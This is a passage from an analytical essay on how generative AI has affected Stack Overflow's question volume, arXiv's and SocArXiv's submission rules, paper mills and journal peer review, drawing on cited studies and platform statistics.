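Most published counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public copy of the site's database. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which uses the data as of 24 October 2026, reports 207,169 questions in March 2014, the peak month, 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. Monthly questions fell by 47% in the nearly nine years between the peak and ChatGPT's release, then by 99% in less than four years.

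Other counts from the same database differ. For December 2025, Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* gives a widely repeated figure of 3,862, but later queries returned two other figures.

| Month | PPC Land, August 2026 | KIberblick, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
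| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |

Both columns count questions, not answers, and only those that still existed on the day of the query. A month's count therefore tends to shrink as users and moderators delete old questions, which would explain the lower October figures for March 2014, December 2024 and July 2026. The figures for December 2025 and June 2026 rose, perhaps because moderators restored some questions or the company changed what the public database includes. These differences are tiny compared with the overall fall.

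A few figures measure something else. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reports about 300 questions a month, but it appeared on 5 January, so that figure probably covers only the first days of the month. Some studies count questions and answers together as "posts". None of these numbers measures how many people still read the archive.

### The decline before ChatGPT

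AI can't explain the first 47%. Slashdot dates the decline to about 2014, when the site began closing questions more aggressively, often because someone had asked something similar before. PPC Land mentions a study in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) cites a 2018 blog post in which the company itself wrote that the site wasn't very welcoming.

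The site's success may also have contributed. Programmers who found an old answer through a search engine had no reason to post the question again, and each year the archive covered more of the common problems.

Neither explanation accounts for the speed of the later fall. The table below combines PPC Land's yearly totals with the share of developers who said in Stack Overflow's annual survey that they used AI tools. The survey figures come from the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

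| Year | New questions | Change from the year before | Developers using AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% | 44% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% | 62% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% | 79% |

For comparison, the total fell by 28% from 2020 to 2022. Moderators would have had to become dramatically harsher each year to explain the later figures, and there is no sign that they did. But their reputation for harshness probably made people more willing to switch. Peter Zaitsev, who founded the database company Percona, asked Techzine why anyone would put up with bad treatment if an alternative exists.

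### Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites

To test whether ChatGPT caused the decline in activity on Stack Overflow or merely coincided with it, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with four others for which ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two of them, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time. The other two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, whose users had more trouble getting access to ChatGPT because OpenAI didn't offer it in Russia or China.

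The study used a difference-in-differences design, like the research on Freelancer.com's cover letters. Activity on the five sites had followed similar trends in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. Relative to the other sites, the fall averaged 15% over that period and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The true effect was probably larger, because some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. The comparison isn't valid much beyond that spring, because capable models soon became available in Russia and China, and models got better at mathematics.

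If junk had been driving out experts, the most experienced users should have cut back most, and average quality should have dropped. The study found neither. It measured quality by the balance of upvotes and downvotes five weeks after posting, and the share of posts with a negative score didn't grow. Experience made less difference than Akerlof's argument would predict:

| Author's earlier posts | Fall relative to comparison sites |
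|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

Votes are an imperfect measure, since voters can miss errors, and moderators were deleting AI answers in those months. Some answerers did seem to be losing interest. Questions fell by about 10%, less than posts as a whole, so answers must have fallen further, and among experienced users the drop was mostly in answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brought less recognition once fewer developers used the site. If so, some contributors did leave, but because their audience was shrinking.

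Activity fell most in widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. People turning to ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow would produce this pattern, but so would a flood of junk answers, because people can most easily post a chatbot's answers on the subjects it handles best.

Burtch and colleagues, whose work del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss, used a different method and found a fall of about 20% on Stack Overflow within 15 weeks. They found no decline in Reddit's software developer communities, which they attribute to stronger social ties there. A chatbot may be all someone needs to fix an error message, but it offers little to someone who wants to talk about a new programming language with other enthusiasts.

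Anyone could paste AI text into Reddit as well, so easy access to AI text evidently doesn't empty a community by itself. However, Kim and colleagues cite a study in which expert users became less active in certain Reddit communities with many loyal members.

The two teams disagree about who left Stack Overflow, but neither found that the best contributors left first. Burtch and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, whereas in the comparison with the mathematics and Russian sites, first-time posters declined least.

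### The easy questions went first

Substitution also predicts that simple questions should have disappeared first, because early chatbots handled them better than hard ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions from 2020 to 2025. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic and 15% were advanced. Three years after its release, 6.7% were basic and 53.8% were advanced. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in subjects that the site already covered heavily, where models had the most material to learn from.

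*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* also found that questions were already becoming longer and harder in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. In a working paper described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders*, Neha Sharma found that many routine questions appear to have moved to AI tools, while more novel problems still needed human experts.

The number of advanced questions probably fell even though their share rose. If the Python percentages applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell by about 86%, from roughly 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, while basic questions fell by about 99%. By 2025 AI could answer many advanced questions too, but people might also have stopped asking them because the experts who used to answer had left.

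Most people who ask a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow are better off, because they get an answer in seconds and nobody closes their question as a duplicate. Other people lose out, because an answer in a private chat never reaches the public archive. KIberblick points out that someone who had the same problem two years later used to find the old answer, along with comments warning that it no longer worked.

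### Whether the experts left

To look more closely at the people who answered, Kim and colleagues sorted users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT. Producers had at least ten posts, of which 80% or more were answers, and made up about 2% of users. Consumers also had at least ten posts, but 80% or more were questions.

After ChatGPT's release, producers posted fewer answers, but the share that askers accepted immediately rose by about two percentage points. Consumers who still answered posted more on average, partly because many people who answered only occasionally had stopped. Consumers' answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and the share accepted fell by about two percentage points.

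Adverse selection requires judges to reward good and bad work alike. On Stack Overflow, the gap in rewards between regular answerers and others who tried to answer seems to have grown, so askers were still telling them apart or at least favouring people with a track record. The evidence is limited because acceptance is one person's decision, the data end in November 2023, and the regular answerers who stayed may have been the best of the group. Still, the change is the opposite of the one on Freelancer.com, where tailored letters lost much of their value.

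The main evidence that experts left is *When Effort Stops Signalling*, a 2026 working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland that covers 24,304 contributors over 17 months. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), users with high reputation left at an increasing rate after generative AI became widely available. Less established users still tended to leave first, but their departures didn't speed up in the same way.

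Experts can leave at a higher rate than before and still be more likely to stay than less established users. Suppose the monthly departure rate stays at 10% for less established users but rises from 2% to 6% for experts. Experts are still less likely to leave, but their departure rate has tripled, which is a serious loss for the site.

Ching argues that experts lose the incentive to contribute when their answers no longer stand out from a chatbot's, which he calls "signal compression". The measured departure rates alone can't confirm that motive, because the same people also had fewer questions to answer and fewer readers to impress, and some had a grievance against the company. When Stack Overflow agreed in May 2024 to give OpenAI access to its content, the announcement received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes, and some users defaced or deleted their own answers in protest, as Scholtz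 and colleagues describe. The acceptance figures also fit poorly with the idea that askers had stopped noticing expertise, at least in the first year.

Even if Ching is right about the motive, the loss of experts isn't necessarily adverse selection. An expert who stops because a chatbot now answers equally well is leaving a channel that people need less, which is closer to substitution. It would be adverse selection if the chatbot's answers were worse and readers rewarded them just as much.

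### Why people miscite the case

Stack Overflow had a flood of wrong answers, a ban on AI-generated answers, a moderators' strike, a collapse in the number of questions and a loss of experts. Listing the events in that order makes each one seem to cause the next.

Coverage of Ching's study oversimplified its findings. TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* says that the best contributors are leaving "in droves", but doesn't mention that less established users tended to leave first. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* presents the research as showing that the decline isn't simply due to people moving to AI. That is true of the experts' departures, but they explain little about why people stopped asking questions. Both articles also say that monthly questions have fallen by nearly 76% since ChatGPT's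 release, but by July 2026 the drop was about 99%.

The timing also makes junk an unlikely main cause. Stack Overflow banned AI answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, and moderators enforced the ban for about six months, but activity still fell by a quarter relative to similar sites during that time. The junk that worried moderators also consisted of answers, which could waste askers' time but didn't compete with their questions for a place on the site.

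Most of the decline since 2022 therefore comes from people asking AI instead of Stack Overflow. Strict moderation probably explains part of the earlier decline and made AI more attractive when it arrived. Some experts did leave, and the loss of questions and readers is enough to explain why many of them did. AI-generated junk may have driven out others, but nobody has yet tested this by comparing subjects that AI answers equally well and that received different amounts of junk.

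## Preprint servers: arXiv's rules for newcomers and its monthly limit

While questions on Stack Overflow dwindled, arXiv was receiving more papers than ever. arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, hosts papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991, and it left Cornell University to become an independent non-profit in July 2026, according to its *latest news* page. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it introduced four restrictions, largely in response to AI-generated papers. These restrictions shut out or delay some honest authors, but there is little sign that junk papers have driven authors away.

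### What arXiv checks

arXiv doesn't check whether a paper's results are right. It checks that a submission is original research of interest to others in the field, that it meets basic standards of presentation and referencing, and that it is in the right subject category. Volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their field, make these judgements. Staff deal with support requests, complaints and appeals, and help to choose the moderators. Neither group gives authors comments on their work.

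Most submissions get a brief look at best. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, including Ginsparg, describes two ways a paper comes under closer inspection. A moderator may notice something odd in the title or abstract and open the paper, or screening software may flag an unusual bibliography, bullet-point formatting or something about the author list, and a moderator then decides. This screening must take far less time than the hours curl's team spent on a false report, but it works best when poor papers look poor at a glance.

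### Twice the papers in two years

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

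Submissions grew fastest in artificial intelligence. Avasthi (2026) reports sixfold growth in two years for that category alone, while Gault (2026) gives the same figure for computer science as a whole. Avasthi's version fits the totals better. If all of computer science had grown sixfold and no other subject had shrunk, computer science would have made up less than a fifth of submissions in 2024, but its actual share was much larger.

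According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv now rejects a larger share of submissions, and the number it holds for closer inspection has grown even faster. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement on the October 2026 limit that a fairly small proportion of authors send large numbers of poor papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. When several groups are racing towards the same result, being crowded out for two weeks could lose an author the credit for being first.

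### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It will probably reject any that arrive without proof of acceptance (Singh, 2025). It said it was receiving a flood of low-effort articles written by language models. A model can produce either kind of paper in minutes, because neither needs new data, experiments or proofs.

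These formats suit honest people with few resources for the same reason. A graduate student without much computing power can still write a good survey or point out a mistake that a whole field is making. That student must now wait, perhaps for months, for a journal or conference to review the paper, while someone with experimental results can post them at once. The delay most harms position papers about current events, such as a proposed law, because the debate may be over before reviewers finish.

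The rule also shifts checking from arXiv's moderators to peer reviewers, who are also short of time. When arXiv announced the rule, Avasthi, a cell biologist who campaigns for open science, argued that even the strongest supporters of open science were starting to build journals by accident.

### An endorsement for new authors

Since 21 January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from someone who already publishes on arXiv. Before that, an academic email address was enough, according to Gault, who describes the change as part of a long battle against AI-generated spam.

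arXiv's endorsement rule will hardly affect a doctoral student whose supervisor regularly posts there. It is harder on a lecturer at a small college, or on a researcher whose colleagues publish only in journals, because they may not know anyone who can endorse them. Newcomers to the terminal program Ghostty apply to the project itself, but newcomers to arXiv have to find an individual willing to endorse them, and a busy stranger has little reason to reply.

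There seems to be no public count of authors who looked for an endorser and failed. They can't submit, so they don't appear in the rejection figures either.

### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are the best measure of how much unchecked AI output gets past moderators. Language models sometimes cite plausible papers that don't exist, and anyone can check whether a cited paper is real. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers and from peer-reviewed journals archived in PubMed Central.

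They searched for each title in two large academic databases, used a language model to set aside references to things like news articles, and looked for the rest on Google Scholar. Some real works still didn't turn up, because the databases had missed them or the software had misread the title, so they measured how much the untraceable share had risen since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. If 3 in every 1,000 references were untraceable then and 7 are now, they would count 4 in every 1,000 as invented. Students also searched by hand for 100 untraceable references from each source, and their results broadly agreed with the estimates.

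| Source | Invented references as a share of all references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (life sciences) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The rise was steepest from the middle of 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Zhao and colleagues projected it to the end of the year and estimated that papers from these four sources contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Almost two thirds of the August figure came from journal articles, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) attributes the whole 2025 total to preprints. Journals also missed about 85% of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints that they later published.

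The problem has probably grown since. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a separate study of biomedical papers, which found that one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that didn't exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, about 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. So moderators were disproportionately rejecting papers with invented references, even though they don't systematically check reference lists. But an estimated 79% of invented references were in papers that arXiv accepted.

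Most of these references appear in papers that a model did not entirely make up. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. A typical affected paper therefore looks ordinary and has one or two bad references. Its results may well be sound, so its author falls somewhere between an honest contributor and a sender of junk.

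On arXiv papers with invented references, the last-named (usually senior) authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on comparable papers. This gives arXiv a statistical reason to be wary of newcomers. But an endorsement rule applies to every newcomer, including the many who check their references, just as the employer in Akerlof's example rejects a whole group.

### A one-year ban for unchecked AI output

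In May 2026, Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and the model's leftover remarks, such as a note to replace a table's sample data with real numbers. Dietterich reasoned that nothing in such a paper can be trusted.

After the year is over, arXiv will take the author's papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder version to CERN Courier, in which suspended authors can ask to return and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three papers.

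The ban punishes carelessness rather than the use of AI, which arXiv permits if authors disclose it. Honest authors who check their own work are most at risk from their colleagues' mistakes, because arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. A statistician who ran the analysis and never saw the final reference list could be banned for a year. arXiv makes an exception for people whose names appear without their consent. In a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the group to find and discipline the member responsible rather than suspend everyone.

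Faulty software could also lead to false accusations. In January 2026, a study by H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on arXiv couldn't be traced. İlter withdrew that result in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after reading the references from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs. Only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented, and none of those 13 was among the 939 citations that the first version had flagged. The original software had, for instance, run the identifiers of real papers together with the text that followed. The invented references were hard to detect automatically because most mixed details from real papers, and two carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. Banning authors based on software alone would therefore punish some innocent authors and miss some guilty ones.

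Specialists in research integrity disagree about whether the ban can work. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin told Times Higher Education that it mainly targets paper mills, which sell fake papers, and that legitimate authors can appeal. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University supports the aim but doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. Staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal, and if they pursued only a few cases, most offenders would have little reason to fear being banned.

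If the reference study's rate of 3.6% held for the roughly 42,000 papers that arXiv received in October 2026, staff would have about 1,500 cases of invented references from that month alone. If they pursued 50 of these, an offender would have about a 3% chance of a ban. That risk might persuade a physicist whose career depends on arXiv to spend an hour checking references, but it would do less to deter a paper mill that can submit under another name.

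*A key science publishing platform is cracking down on AI slop* (2026) suggests that the solution may involve more AI. İlter's results show that such AI tools would need careful testing first.

### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month. theHigherGeometer (2026) lists the main terms in a post on a social network for mathematicians. The limit applies across all subjects and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. A limit of three active submissions at a time has been in place since 2024. Avasthi adds that a paper doesn't count if its author withdraws it before arXiv announces it. Revisions of papers already on the site are limited separately, to one per week after the fifth version.

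Boboris explains that before AI, one person could write only so many papers, so moderators could deal individually with the few people who submitted far more than most. Nobody knows what a reasonable number is now, and the monthly limit is a stopgap while arXiv works that out and improves its tools. arXiv complains in particular of thin papers on narrow questions, single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI.

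Few researchers regularly finish three papers in a month, but many do so occasionally. Avasthi mentions a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting the chapters of a thesis, and anyone with a conference deadline. Teams can avoid the limit by taking turns to submit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate. Avasthi notes that a paper mill can rotate its submitters just as easily. The limit therefore most restricts productive researchers who work alone.

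Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit because moderators have to spend time on them too. This makes it risky to submit anything unusual, since an author could lose half of the month's allowance if moderators decide the paper is unsuitable.

### Should moderators' time limit what researchers can share?

Avasthi objects mainly that the limit ties how much research people can share to how many hours volunteers have available. Someone who uses AI well may now get from a question to a result in days, and the researchers who work fastest are the first to reach the limit. Avasthi also wants people to post small pieces of work, such as a failed experiment or a single figure with its data, because these can help others long before a full paper would be ready. arXiv, by contrast, wants authors to send only finished, polished papers.

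Avasthi wants moderators to prioritize papers that link to their data, code and a record of how the authors used AI. Honest researchers produce this material anyway, but it would be much harder to fake convincingly for hundreds of papers. Software could also check whether the statistics follow from the data.

Dietterich defends the limit as fair because a few authors are using up time that moderators owe to everyone. Sigurðsson had already responded to the call for better software in July, saying that plenty of tools exist, but that testing them and building them into a working system takes a lot of effort, and they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt. Boboris presents the limit as temporary, although Avasthi notes that arXiv has promised only to monitor and adjust it and has given no criteria for lifting it.

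Avasthi makes a stronger point in asking why arXiv limits everybody if a small group causes most of the trouble. Moderators could already limit individuals, and the endorsement rule should make it harder for those people to return under new names. Individual limits would spare honest authors, but someone has to decide on each one and perhaps defend it on appeal, whereas software can apply a general limit automatically. This reasoning supports a temporary general limit better than a permanent one.

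The proposal to reward evidence of real work would suit laboratory and computational research, but it would help less in mathematics and theoretical physics, where there is often little to attach besides the argument. AI can also generate code and data, so moderators or their software would have to check the attachments.

### Submissions since the limit

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was another record and 4% more than in September. Doubling every two years works out at about 3% a month, so the limit had no visible effect on the total. If papers beyond each person's first two had made up a fifth of September's submissions, the total should have dropped noticeably. Either there were far fewer of these papers or other people submitted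 them. A single month can't settle which, and the limit could still share moderators' time more fairly without reducing the total.

None of these figures suggests that honest authors are giving up on arXiv, though rising totals could hide some departures. Most will probably stay, because posting a paper already written for a journal takes little extra effort. Under Cao's model, a small reward is enough to justify that effort. Posting can also bring a lot of credit, especially in AI research, where Richardson says that having a paper on arXiv can be an achievement in itself.

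### SocArXiv's restrictions by subject

SocArXiv, a much smaller preprint server for the social sciences, accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Its monthly average is about what arXiv receives in five hours. Its volunteer moderators were struggling too. The software couldn't sort papers by subject, so every moderator looked at every paper, and they also had to approve every revision. They were rejecting a much larger share of papers than before.

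SocArXiv began requiring submitters to have an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers, and stopped taking papers from outside the social sciences. It then paused submissions about AI for 90 days, except for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and, case by case, empirical social research on AI's effects. SocArXiv wrote an AI policy during the pause. In announcing it, Cohen (2026) explains that the organisers wanted to relieve the moderators and encourage people with papers about AI to submit them elsewhere.

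A moderator can usually tell a paper's topic from its title, so filtering by topic takes less time than judging quality. But the pause excluded careful theoretical essays about AI along with those a chatbot had written in a minute. The ORCID requirement takes a newcomer a few minutes to meet and doesn't depend on knowing an established author. Because it is so easy to meet, it does little to stop people determined to send junk.

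## Journals: paper mills, rising submissions and scarce reviewers

Unlike arXiv, a journal is supposed to check whether a paper's results are sound. An editor first turns away unsuitable submissions (desk rejection). Unpaid specialists then review the rest, often spending hours on each. Journals also faced a large trade in fake papers long before ChatGPT, so AI has caused only some of their current difficulties.

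### Paper mills before ChatGPT

A paper mill is a business that produces papers, sells places on their author lists and submits them to journals. Its customers are mostly academics and hospital doctors who need publications to graduate or win promotion. Some mills also sell citations or pay editors to accept their papers. Before language models, mills saved work by filling in templates, reusing images and running other people's text through software that swapped in synonyms. The software turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", and odd phrases like this helped investigators find the papers.

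The largest known paper mill case involves Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Hindawi published many special issues, which are collections on one theme run by guest editors from outside the journal. Mills got their papers approved for these issues through cooperative guest editors and reviewers. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023 alone, and Wiley then stopped using the Hindawi name.

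In March 2023, Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from Web of Science, its index of scholarly journals, which hurt honest authors too. Many universities count only papers in indexed journals, so a sound paper still under review at one of the 19 became worth much less to its author. The same thing happens in Akerlof's car market, where good cars lose value because buyers judge them by the average.

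To hire a paper mill, someone has to find a seller, pay and knowingly do something wrong. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, contrasts this with having a model draft a paper, which authors can easily excuse because the research and ideas still feel like their own. Dahl, who runs the submission system ScholarOne, thinks AI drafting will harm research more than deliberate fraud because far more people will do it.

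### Formulaic papers and the growth of mills

Public health datasets make such papers especially easy to produce. The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data on the diets, blood tests and illnesses of thousands of people. Anyone can pick one measurement and one disease, test whether they are linked, and have a model write up the result.

In a 2025 *PLOS Biology* paper, Suchak and colleagues reported finding an average of four papers of this kind a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in 2024 by early October. Many of the reported links may be due to chance. If 100 people each test a measurement that has nothing to do with depression, about five will find a "significant" link at the usual threshold, even if nobody cheats. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this in 28 papers about depression, only 13 of the links remained significant.

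Their search detects a format, so it can't distinguish between papers written by a mill, a model or a sincere student. Richardson and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) tried to count the output of mills directly, using lists of suspect papers that investigators had compiled from signs such as duplicated images and odd phrases. They found that the number of suspected mill papers was doubling every year and a half, compared with every 15 years for the scientific literature as a whole. Investigators often flag papers years after publication, so this growth rate is weak evidence of the effect of AI.

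In a 2026 *BMJ* study, Scancar and colleagues trained a language model to recognise the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers, then applied it to 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The model flagged almost 10% of them. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT. A flag means only that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of known mill papers. If the model wrongly flagged even 5% of genuine papers, about half of the flagged papers would be genuine.

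### More submissions and fewer willing reviewers

Submissions to the largest publishers are growing much faster than the literature did for much of the twentieth century, when it grew 4% to 6% a year. According to company reports that Achim cites, Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. Springer Nature received 3.1 million in 2025, an increase of more than 30%. These totals count a paper again each time its author submits it to another journal, so they overstate the number of new papers.

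Submissions have since grown faster at journals that use ScholarOne, a submission system shared by many publishers. Dahl reports that they rose 33% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Journals that had received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 grew by 81%, while those with more than 1,500 grew by 20%. Dahl suggests that some authors may be aiming AI-assisted papers at the journals least able to screen them, but adds that the same pattern would appear if new research communities were finding accessible journals. Chance also exaggerates the difference, because some of the small journals happened to have a quiet quarter in 2025.

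Editors have responded by rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. Desk rejections on ScholarOne rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions on submissions rose by 43%. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49 over the same period, which implies that acceptances still grew by about 17%, though honest authors may hold a smaller share of them.

Finding reviewers has become harder over the same period. Reviewers accepted 43% of the invitations they received through ScholarOne in 2018, but only 22% in 2024. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) says that invitations more than doubled and the pool of reviewers grew by 54%. Since the acceptance rate roughly halved, the total number of accepted invitations stayed about the same, which means about a third fewer reviews per person.

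So reviewers are doing roughly as much work in total as in 2018, but submissions have grown. The headline figure is therefore weaker evidence that reviewers are leaving than it first appears. The decline also began long before ChatGPT. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

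Editors struggle to find reviewers partly because of whom they ask. Silverchair, the company that owns ScholarOne, found that editors get the best response from people they already know, and that their most common methods of finding reviewers work worst. Researchers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Editors now send about 4.5 invitations for each review they secure. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, and honest authors' papers make no progress while they wait.

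### What happened at Organization Science

The most detailed figures from a single journal come from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026. All four authors are editors there, so they could see rejected papers as well as published ones.

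Submissions were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. Just over half of the earlier period came after ChatGPT's release, so if AI had already raised submissions during 2023, the full increase since the release is larger than 42%.

Gartenberg and colleagues scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and checked a sample of 230 full manuscripts to confirm that abstracts were, on average, a fair guide to the full text. After ChatGPT's release, submissions with little or no sign of AI fell, but AI-assisted submissions rose by more. The table covers papers submitted after the release.

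| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers that used a little AI did about as well as those that used none. Papers scoring above 30% did much worse, and Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were reacting to their quality without realising that a model had written them. This is encouraging for honest authors because it suggests editors could still tell many weak papers from good ones. Papers scoring above 70% made up only 10% of submissions over the whole period and 15% of desk rejections, although their share was growing.

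AI may not have made those papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavier AI use no longer had a significant effect on the editors' decisions. Perhaps people who rely heavily on AI tend to submit weaker papers anyway. Editors can also see who the authors are, so bias against certain authors could produce the same result.

Pressure to publish seems to explain part of the increase. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by how much they publish in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools that had published much more in these journals after the ranking began in 2005, and matched them with 48 that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the first group rose by about one paper per school per year relative to the second group. Almost all of the extra papers were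 AI-assisted. The measure of pressure is rough, but the result suggests that a school's rewards influence how its researchers use AI.

The journal kept up by recruiting more volunteer editors, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, but the additions kept the average workload of deputy editors and reviewers roughly steady, so there is little sign yet that good papers wait longer or get less attention.

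The fall in low-AI submissions could mean that honest authors are leaving, but it could equally mean that the same authors have started using AI. Gartenberg and colleagues used 15 years of submission records to count each team's earlier papers. The same records could show whether authors who regularly submitted good papers before ChatGPT have stopped submitting, but the study doesn't report this.

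### More papers, and prose that misleads

Submissions could also rise because researchers are getting more done. Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors before and after their first abstract with signs of AI assistance, using similar authors without such signs as a control group. After adopting AI, authors posted about 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of AI. Someone who posts many papers is more likely to have one flagged as AI-assisted, so authors may appear to adopt AI just when they are being productive.

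Their finding that complex writing went with success in unassisted papers but with failure in AI-assisted ones may partly reflect slow publication. Papers still unpublished in June 2024 counted as failures, though some had been online for only a few months and were probably still under review. These delays are unlikely to explain the whole result, however, because reviewers' scores at ICLR followed the same pattern.

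The pattern at *Organization Science* looks like the opposite, since papers that were easier to read were less likely to be desk rejected. Both studies used the same readability formula, but Kusumegi and colleagues treated long words and sentences as a sign of sophistication, while Gartenberg and colleagues treated them as bad writing. Both found that AI-assisted text was more complex. Whether complexity helped an author before AI seems to depend on the field.

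AI-assisted authors also cited more books and slightly newer papers, and the papers they cited were no better known than before. This could mean AI search helps people find neglected work, but a model can also add references that its user never reads.

Polished prose may mainly burden the later stages of review. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of a discussion among journal editors, one editor says that conscientious authors now use AI to present their work better. Their papers are harder to reject at first glance, so more of them go to associate editors. Honest authors who improve their writing can therefore add to the queue, as junk submissions do. Another editor had begun rejecting incoherent papers more quickly but couldn't tell whether AI was responsible for them.

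### How busy reviewers attract more submissions

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) explains how a rise in submissions can lead to further rises. In its model, authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and a top journal can publish only a fixed number of papers. Submitting takes time and delays publication elsewhere. If the benefit of publishing in the top journal is five times the burden of submitting, authors submit when they think they have at least a 20% chance of acceptance.

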